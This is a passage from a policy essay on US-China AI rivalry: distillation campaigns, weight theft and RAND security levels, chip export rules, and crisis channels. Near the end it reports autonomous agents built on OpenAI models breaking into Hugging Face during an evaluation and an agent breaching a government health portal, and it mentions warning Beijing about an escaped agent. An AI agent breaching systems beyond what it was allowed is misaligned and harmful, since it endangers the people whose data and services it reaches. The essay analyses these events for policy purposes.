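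In September the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

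The agencies also claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but gave no measurement of how much any model had improved.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period had ended and seven months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek published later, but a reader still cannot tell which copied answers went into which model.

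### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies' description would fit either six billion or sixty billion copied tokens. Both are small fractions of the text developers use to train a frontier model, which Toner describes as several trillion words. But the amount of distilled data is a poor guide to its value, because developers usually add it late in training, when a modest number of good examples can change a model's behaviour considerably.

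Toner said that the public evidence does not show how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress, and that distillation is unlikely to be the main factor. Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told the House select committee in April that distillation could improve a model only to a limited extent. He thought that Chinese laboratories had stayed close to American ones through more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and other factors. He also pointed to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Toner and Chan gave their judgements five months before the agencies' advisory, so neither could take it into account.

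80,000 Hours comes closer to quantifying the effect of distillation, crediting it with much of the difference between the lag that compute alone would predict for China and the shorter actual lag. But some of that difference could instead come from Chinese engineers using scarce chips better than the prediction assumed.

Both the accusers and the accused have an interest in how much of China's AI progress is attributed to distillation. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and some critics take China's rapid progress as evidence that the restrictions have failed. Anthropic replies that this progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that copying at scale requires advanced chips. The Chinese companies would prefer that their progress be credited to their own work.

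*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, published by the law and policy forum Just Security, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign helps the laboratory that runs it. The benefit varies with the ability copied and with how well the laboratory uses the data. The accused companies could best find out by training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the results.

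### The Chinese reply

The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In May, an essay on a Fudan University website, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), gave a fuller reply. It argues mainly that distillation is ordinary practice and that Americans call it theft only when Chinese companies do it.

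American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the technique legitimate. Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca, and Berkeley researchers trained one called Vicuna, partly on text from OpenAI's models. American companies have also distilled each other's models. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using its outputs to train his company xAI's models.

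The essay's most striking example is weaker because it did not involve covert copying of a closed product. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2. Developers soon discovered that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor confirmed this. Cursor was discourteous to Moonshot in not mentioning its use of the model at first, but Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5 for others to build on.

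Researchers commonly distil commercial models, and Toner says the industry largely accepts this if they are not building a competitor. The American companies object to rivals who break their terms of service to build competing models. Kratsios condemns only large-scale, covert copying.

It is less clear whether breaking those terms amounts to theft. The Fudan essay says that no clear legal precedent settles whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property, and the Just Security article calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. The Fudan essay also notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The settlement makes it harder for American negotiators to present the dispute as one between thieves and inventors, though it does not excuse the Chinese companies.

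The Fudan essay and the American advisory disagree most about how much distillation matters. The essay argues that a developer cannot use distillation to copy network architecture or efficient ways of running a model, and it credits DeepSeek and Alibaba with original work in those areas. Yet it also predicts that American countermeasures could suddenly raise the cost of the late stages of training and cause a shortage of good synthetic data. So although it treats distillation as overrated, it expects Chinese companies to suffer, at least for a while, if they lose it. In the longer run, it expects the countermeasures to push Chinese developers to innovate faster.

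### Access that American companies can withdraw

Answers copied from an AI model lose value as better models appear, whereas Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb kept its value after he stopped meeting his courier. Anthropic says that when it released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Its engineers evidently wanted answers from the newest model much more than they wanted more from the old one.

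Chinese laboratories do not yet have answers from models that American companies have not released, so the third premise of the leakage objection, that nobody trades for what they already have, does not rule out bargaining over them. Access to those models is more like uranium ore or chips than a stolen blueprint, because a leader can deliver it in instalments and stop.

If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, China depends heavily on continued access to American models, and the United States can bargain by offering or withholding it. If distillation matters much less, as the Fudan essay argues, the United States has little to bargain with here, but China has not gained much from the copying either. Distillation supports the objection only if it is both very important to China and beyond American control.

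American control is incomplete. OpenAI's efforts have not ended the copying, and the Just Security author regards the companies' defences as little more than triage. But defences can be useful without stopping every distiller. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' recommendations, which include quietly giving suspected distillers altered answers or answers from a weaker model. Distillers who suspect this have to check data they would otherwise have trusted, much as Kurchatov had to check his spies' reports.

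The better the defences against copying, the more legal access is worth in negotiations. Suppose that answers from the newest American models are worth 10 points a month to Chinese laboratories. If American companies block or spoil only 20 per cent of the copying, legal access would add 2 points a month, and China would concede no more than that to get it. If they stop 80 per cent, it would add 8 points. Better defences and earlier talks therefore support each other, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to secure the laboratories first and offer a deal later.

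Toner warned that many ways of clamping down on distillation would also affect legitimate customers. A company can fully prevent outsiders from distilling a model only by denying them access, as Anthropic has done with Mythos, which it reserves for selected partners, but then it earns much less from the model. Companies also cannot cut off access to models whose weights are already public. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes one of these, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can run on their own machines.

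Cutting off access would not undo past copying either. The Chinese laboratories would keep the answers they have collected and the models they trained on them, and other Chinese developers can build on those models once their weights are public. The gains might even compound if copied abilities let a laboratory improve its next model without further copying. Distillation would then be more like stealing a blueprint, and control over access would give less leverage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model was the first to help with its own training (CNAS 2026).

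### What the two sides could trade

The simplest trade would be a licence under which American companies sold Chinese laboratories the right to train on their models' outputs, perhaps on condition that the new models kept certain safeguards and the buyers stopped covert copying. But a licence would help a rival advance. In a close military competition, an American government would probably refuse to allow the sale of outputs from the best American models at any price China would pay. It might accept a licence for older models, from which Chinese laboratories would learn less.

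In a more likely bargain, Chinese companies would end covert distillation and the United States would hold back sanctions. Congress and outside experts have already proposed such sanctions. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The committee's version would have required the executive branch to identify within 180 days who was extracting American models, publish a list of them and consider adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. It would also have allowed, but not required, the president to freeze their property.

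*From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, by the same Just Security author, explains why this discretion matters. A president who may impose sanctions can delay them or make them conditional on the other side's conduct, while automatic penalties leave nothing to negotiate. If the Chinese laboratories stopped their campaigns, closed the fraudulent accounts and made commitments the United States could verify, the president could choose not to go further.

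In an earlier plan for three stages of escalating sanctions, the author also recommended stating from the start how the laboratories could get the sanctions lifted, and exempting discussions of AI safety and risk. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the government should also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Chips would give negotiators a second thing to trade, and China is more open about wanting them.

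Both governments would have something to gain from such a deal. Sanctions would disrupt American companies that use Chinese models, and China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American industry depends on. American companies could partly check compliance without entering a Chinese laboratory, because the copying takes place on their own services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Anthropic would miss distillers who were better at hiding, and Beijing could dispute findings based on records that only Anthropic had seen.

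American officials have so far both accused China and negotiated with it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that NSTM-4 came out as Trump was preparing for a trip to Beijing. The day after its release, the State Department sent Beijing a formal message about distillation. The two governments still agreed in September to their channel for reporting AI incidents.

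The Chinese denial is a more practical obstacle, because a government cannot easily promise to stop something that it says is not happening. Negotiators could avoid the problem with a rule that bars companies in each country from covertly training competing models on the other country's commercial services. China could accept such a rule without admitting anything, and it would gain some protection for Alibaba's closed models. But the agencies claim only that Beijing probably knew of the campaigns, not that it ordered them, so the rule would achieve little unless the Chinese government enforced it against companies whose success it wants.

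## Theft of model weights

A laboratory that distils an American model has to keep querying it, and the company that owns the model can close the laboratory's account. A thief who copies the weights needs nothing more from the company, which makes the leakage objection stronger for stolen weights than it was for the atomic bomb in 1945. Soviet engineers still needed four years to build a bomb from Fuchs's description, whereas stolen weights are already the finished product.

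According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), someone who had stolen a model's weights would need only its architecture, which they might work out from the weights, and enough compute to run it. Reproducing GPT-4 independently would have required the data, the algorithmic insights and the compute for a training run that reportedly cost $78 million. RAND put the running cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

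The owner also cannot supervise how a thief uses the model. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who uses Claude to plan a cyberattack, but it cannot see what anyone does with a stolen copy on their own computers. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Weights are easier to guard than ideas, however, because the files are so large. A spy can pick up some insights by seeing someone else's screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), but the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. If a laboratory limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to send out a two-terabyte file, and the laboratory might notice the transfer in that time.

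### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. It lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It also sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and each security level is the protection a laboratory would need against the corresponding class.

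| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence services |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those services |

The experts mostly agreed about what the weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about states. They judged that eight of the 38 methods were out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but probably feasible for states. Even the top security level does not guarantee protection against the most capable states. *Securing AI Model Weights* gave only preliminary requirements for that level, and the more detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" them.

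RAND's feasibility estimates are for a single operation, but a state can try again. If each attempt had a hypothetical 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The "or soon will" in the objection's first premise is therefore more plausible for a patient intelligence service than a single failed attempt would suggest.

### How well the laboratories are protected

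The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, which means they can keep out most criminals but not a skilled team working for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's interviews. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined the defences of both laboratories, said neither was fully at level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the laboratories spent too little on security for the risks they describe and that the government should require them to do more.

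Anthropic disputed the account of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. According to the Greek news site Newsit, OpenAI replied that security was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

Anthropic objects to how RAND arrived at the grade, but it had already agreed with its critics on the main point. According to Faisal, the company's August risk report called its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The report placed sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of the company's safeguards, and added that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

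The companies are trying to improve their security. In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, and that it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). But stricter controls on staff and research data can slow the development of new models, as Newsit notes, so a laboratory may lose part of its lead by protecting it.

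### Known thefts and suspected ones

Model weights can be poorly secured without having been stolen. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is LLaMA, which Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer.

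Neither leak resembles the theft that Khanna fears. Both apparently came from people who had legitimate access, and both made the weights public, so no government gained a private advantage. LLaMA's secrecy also lost its value quickly, because Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023.

Other known breaches did not involve the theft of a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. Linwei Ding took files about the systems used to train Google's models. When Reuters covered Khanna's letter, it found few public cases of stolen weights.

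Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said on a podcast that he was 90 per cent sure Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, but he has published no proof. He also argued that the laboratories vet their staff far less strictly than defence contractors do, which would make it easier for a spy to get hired but does not show that one has been.

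Coxon's 90 per cent also refers to spies, who may have no access to the weights. If he is right, and a spy who was present had a one in three chance of getting a full copy out, the chance of theft through an insider would be 30 per cent.

A lack of public reports of weight theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It took half a century for the public to learn that Theodore Hall had passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

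The conduct of China's leading companies is indirect evidence, suggestive at best, that they did not have the weights of the newest Claude models at the time. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. MiniMax hurried to switch to a new version of Claude the day after its release. A company that had the weights would have had no need to do either, because it could put as many questions as it liked to its own copy. This does not rule out theft by an intelligence service, which could hold a stolen model without sharing it with Alibaba and might prefer to use it quietly for hacking.

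So the public record supports the claim that a capable state could steal weights much better than the claim that one has.

### What the stolen file lacks

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them, just as a bomb's design was useless without plutonium. How much this limits a thief depends on what the thief wants to do. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, a hacking unit with 80 chips could run ten copies at once, which may be all it needs. A country that wanted the model to write software for its companies, or to do research in all its laboratories, would need a vast number of chips.

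The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Stealing the weights of an American model would give China a better model but no more chips. If both countries then ran that model on all of their chips, American users would get about 16 times as much work out of it.

A thief can adjust a stolen model but cannot train its successor from the weights alone, because they do not contain the data, code and experience behind the training run. The theft also does not reveal what the victim is now training, unless the thief gets back into the victim's systems.

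Stolen weights do make it easier for the thief to train its own models, though. A laboratory with the weights can distil the model from its full output probabilities instead of its text alone, without paying fees or facing attempts to block it. It can also study how the model works internally.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

Suppose Chinese laboratories are always six months behind American ones, and in January a spy steals the newest American model. The rival can use it at once, but the table assumes that it does not speed up the rival's own research.

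| Month | Newest American model | Best model the rival has built | Best model the rival can use | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | January's | Last July's | January's (stolen) | 6 months |
| March | March's | Last September's | January's (stolen) | 4 months |
| May | May's | Last November's | January's (stolen) | 2 months |
| July | July's | January's | January's | None |

The rival's gain is six months on the day of the theft and falls to zero by July, when it would have had an equally good model without stealing. The gain averages three months over the half-year. It starts at five months if the rival needs a month to get the model running, and at three if its spy could reach only a three-month-old model.

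A theft of this kind would weaken the American position in talks about what happens that spring, but it would matter much less to an agreement meant to last ten years.

Two changes to the example favour the leakage objection. The first is to count models that American companies have not yet released, which the measured lag leaves out. If a company holds back its newest model for three months, the rival is nine months behind that model and would gain all nine by stealing it.

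Second, theft could be repeated. A rival that could steal the newest model every three months would never be more than three months behind, and on average a month and a half behind. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. An intruder who stayed that long could keep China close behind indefinitely, although China would still depend on American laboratories for each new model and on its own chips to run it.

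### If the stolen model speeds up research

Aschenbrenner thought that weights would matter enormously once models could automate AI research. That change may have started. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

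So the assumption in the table needs relaxing. Suppose the rival's researchers work twice as fast while the stolen model is better than anything they have built. They then match January's American model in April instead of July. By April the Americans have made three more months of progress. If both sides then progress at equal speed, the rival stays three months behind instead of six.

If the theft multiplies the rival's research speed by *s*, the lag shrinks permanently from 6 months to 6/*s* months. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the lasting gain is 1.4 to 4 months.

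These figures are probably too high for China today. METR compared recent progress with an earlier period, but the gain from theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the models Chinese researchers already use. If their own models made them 1.5 times as fast and the stolen one would make them twice as fast, *s* would be only 1.33 and the lasting gain would be a month and a half. The advantage would also fade as their own models approached the stolen one.

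Experiments also need chips. Suppose half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and the stolen model halves only the remaining time. The project then takes three-quarters as long, so *s* is again 1.33. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop AI from accelerating research further, but it was studying one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. A laboratory with fewer chips may reach a bottleneck sooner.

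Faster progress also raises the value of each theft. If American laboratories now advance twice as fast as before, a six-month lag contains as much progress as a one-year lag once did, and a rival can close it in a day by stealing a model. Once a model can do most AI research by itself, stealing it could cause the sudden jump in power that, under Powell's rule, makes bargaining fail. This is the best reason to think the objection will grow stronger.

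### The compute gap and the November rule

A rival with a stolen research model would still have to run it, so the value of a theft depends on how many chips the rival can get. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The Netherlands and the United States have kept the most advanced chip-making machines from China, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026.

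China uses American chips to narrow the gap, and they should account for about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

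American rules had restricted the shipment of chips to China but not this kind of renting. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to close the gap, which took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies worldwide and counts linked centres together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to such customers.

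The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the servers in Malaysia held eight such chips each, as is common, the engineers were using more than three times the limit. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Companies must also get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American firms that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

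The Trump administration wanted to limit Chinese use of American chips to train the best models, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Laboratories also need chips to run models, so the rule makes a stolen model less valuable too. But it cannot prevent small-scale use. If each copy needs eight chips, a thief could run more than 90 copies of a stolen model without reaching the limit, even without using the chips already in China.

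Control of chips may not last. Groves bet that Soviet uranium would remain scarce, and he was wrong. In January 2026 the American government approved sales of the H200 to China, but Beijing wanted to protect the Chinese chip industry and told its AI companies to hold off buying the chip. Beijing evidently doesn't expect to depend on American chips forever.

### Trading chips for safety

If China most needs compute, the United States could offer some in return for commitments on AI safety. The two governments came close to discussing this at their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted relief from export controls, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). The talks made no meaningful progress.

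Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the United States was right to refuse such a trade in 2024 and should refuse it again. He also considers a grand bargain to end the competition unrealistic and undesirable. He wants the two governments to talk only about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them, because he thinks managing those risks serves both countries. Those talks would not require concessions on chips.

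Theft strengthens one argument against selling chips to China in return for concessions. A chip is worth more to a laboratory that has a stolen frontier model to run on it. If American negotiators suspected a theft, they would therefore be selling chips that were more dangerous than they looked, though China should also be willing to concede more for them.

Another drawback of selling chips outright is that the buyer keeps them even if it later breaks its safety commitments. Rented computing power is easier to withdraw, and the November rule requires a licence from Washington for much of it. Before the rule, Chinese companies could rent American chips in Malaysia without Washington's permission, so American negotiators could hardly offer that permission in a bargain. Washington could now grant a temporary licence for a known data centre and decline to renew it if the tenant broke its commitments.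 The licence would still help a competitor train its next model, and the bargain would work only if Americans could tell whether the tenant was keeping its commitments.

The administration has not presented the rule as part of a bargain. It announced the rule as Trump was setting off to meet Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that he often takes punitive technology measures against Beijing before such meetings. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two presidents still promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. They announced no breakthrough and no exchange of chips for safety. The episode shows that Beijing still cares a good deal about access to American chips, whatever its spies may have obtained.

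### Thieves whom both governments fear

Terrorists or criminals could also steal a model, and their theft would not give it to the other side of a negotiation. A group that wanted to release a dangerous virus or shut down banks could use the stolen model to threaten either country. Singer notes that criminals can misuse a model anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen, and that neither government can contain such misuse alone.

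In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, expressed a related fear. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability that endangers Chinese infrastructure, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. He was evidently worried partly about the American government, since he wrote that "some countries" as well as organisations had such abilities. But if a criminal group stole Mythos, the danger he described would get worse, and he would have no American official to complain to.

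RAND put terrorists in the same class as crime syndicates, so a laboratory that fully met level 3 should be able to keep them out. OpenAI and Anthropic may be just below that level. Terrorists could also buy weights from a corrupt official or steal them from another thief. If a Chinese agency copied an American model, terrorists could steal that copy instead, and it might be less well protected than the original.

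Open-weight models make this danger less dependent on theft, because criminals can eventually download a model with similar abilities. Preventing a theft therefore delays them only by the few months that AISI found open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skill. Banks and hospitals can use that time to fix the weaknesses the new model can find. The delay is useful, but because it is short, the release of dangerous open models is as much a subject for talks as the security of closed ones.

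The two governments' interests diverge as the security level rises. Both benefit if American and Chinese laboratories can keep out criminals, and they could exchange advice on doing so without giving up much, since RAND has already published its recommended measures. But Levels 4 and 5 would protect American weights from China's intelligence services. If the Chinese government hoped to steal those weights, it would want American laboratories to be secure against everyone except China.

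## Whether norms and crisis channels depend on holding secrets

Rival governments can exchange advice on keeping criminals out of their laboratories. They can also agree on norms, which are rules they expect each other to follow although no court enforces them, or on crisis channels, which are standing lines for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Writers who reject the second premise of the leakage objection think early talks were always meant to produce such norms and channels.

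A norm or a crisis channel exists only while both sides take part. Each government has to know the rule and know that the other knows it. If Chinese spies stole a private White House list of the AI incidents that would justify a call to Beijing, they would learn how American officials think, but the two countries would still have no shared threshold for calling. The Americans would not know that Beijing had the list, so they could not count on Chinese officials to understand a call or to make one in the same circumstances.

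Spying can still provide some of the benefits of talks. In the early 1980s Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, reported that Soviet leaders really feared a Western nuclear attack, and his reports helped persuade Western leaders to speak more carefully. But Moscow had never admitted this fear to London, so London could not address it openly without endangering Gordievsky.

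### The hotline of 1963

The direct line between Washington and Moscow is the best-known crisis channel. In April 1962 the United States included rapid communications between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty. The Soviet Union proposed something similar that July but, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, would not separate the idea from the rest of its disarmament programme. During the Cuban missile crisis in October, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to wait hours for each other's letters. In December American negotiators proposed a communications link that could be adopted on its own, and the two countries signed an agreement on 20 June 1963.

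The agreement's annex, which appears in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), shows that the line depended little on withholding secrets. Each government gave the other four sets of telegraph equipment, so that Moscow could write in Russian and Washington in English. Each also prepared the coded tapes that the other needed to read its messages, and delivered them through the other's embassy. Stealing an American tape in Washington would therefore have given the Soviets something they were about to receive anyway. Both governments did protect their own cipher machines by using a commercial Norwegian model for the line.

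The United States had no basic bomb secret left to trade by then, because the Soviet Union had already built even hydrogen bombs. Washington still obtained this crisis channel, so a leader can get one without unstolen secrets. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to keep Moscow from misunderstanding the movements of their fleet in the Mediterranean. The two governments later added satellite circuits and fax machines.

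Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step" and hoped that broader measures would follow. The hotline is a weak precedent for early engagement, though, because the two governments set it up 18 years after Hiroshima and only after they had come close to war. It shows that rivals can build a channel without a secret to trade, but not that they will do so before a crisis.

### Safety technology that a rival should have

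Safety technology is a harder test, because the leader does hold secrets and must decide whether to share them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). One of his examples is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration began fitting these locks to American weapons in Europe and let the Soviets know about the idea.

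The Americans had good reason to want Moscow to copy their weapon locks, because a Soviet weapon that a rogue officer could not fire made the United States safer too. The secret of the lock had almost no bargaining value, since the Americans were willing to give it away, but sharing it benefited both sides. If Soviet spies had stolen the idea first, the United States would still have benefited.

Washington did not always share so readily. It refused to help China with such locks in the 1990s, and it withheld them from Pakistan after 2001 although it spent heavily on helping to guard the Pakistani arsenal. Ding argues that more complex technologies are harder to share. A scientist can explain the basic idea of a lock in a conversation, but to help fit an advanced one, the scientist has to pass on tacit knowledge and may learn or reveal a good deal about how the weapon works. Ding thinks such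 cooperation depends on communities of scientists who trust one another enough to work together without exposing sensitive designs. American and Russian laboratories built such relationships in the 1990s.

Ding's study therefore supports the claim that engagement can be valuable without bargaining over secrets, but it also shows that safety talks cannot always avoid secrets. The same problem arises with AI. Singer wants Washington and Beijing to compare how they test models, but warns that neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into the models. A crisis channel could also expose secrets, because an American official who warns Beijing that an AI agent has escaped may have to say what the agent can do. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel's durability would depend on how the two sides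 protect sensitive information.

A leak could make such conversations easier because the leader would have less to hide, but discovering the leak can make them harder. In the mid-1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on ways to guard nuclear material. Political anger ended the exchanges after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China, in a report published in 1999, of stealing American warhead designs. If the accusation was correct, the exchanges ended even though American scientists had fewer secrets to protect from their Chinese colleagues than they had thought.

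### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The American and Chinese governments have taken five notable steps on AI since 2024. None involved an exchange of algorithms or weights.

| Meeting | What it fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The two governments held their first official talks on AI | They agreed no joint statement, project or rules |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How each side would show that it complied |
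| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments would begin a regular dialogue on AI | Its agenda, format and participants |
| Washington, September 2026 | A next exchange by November and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count and what a warning should contain |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | What the rule covers and how anyone would monitor it |

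According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team at the Geneva talks. The team treated the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which focused on safety and misuse.

Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, the White House announced that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks for this statement, though the presidents might have agreed on the principle without them. It also cites Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that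 the two countries need to agree on red lines. An AI system that advises an officer on whether an attack is under way could influence a launch even if the officer makes the final decision.

The official AI talks then lapsed for about two years. During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to discuss keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and said talks might begin within four to eight weeks. Trump was less enthusiastic and told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails while competing. On 3 September, well after Bessent's eight weeks had passed, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, still described the dialogue as one the governments had agreed to restart (*Beijing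 and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Xiao also faulted Beijing for not publicly setting out its own agenda.

The September summit in Washington added the incident channel and a deadline for the next exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements together. The White House called the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue, but the texts are otherwise close, and both commit the governments to the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

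A crisis channel might cover incidents like some recent ones. In July hundreds of autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Xiao notes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face incident. According to VOA, Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a common threshold for telling the other country, and probably assign technical staff to run the system. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

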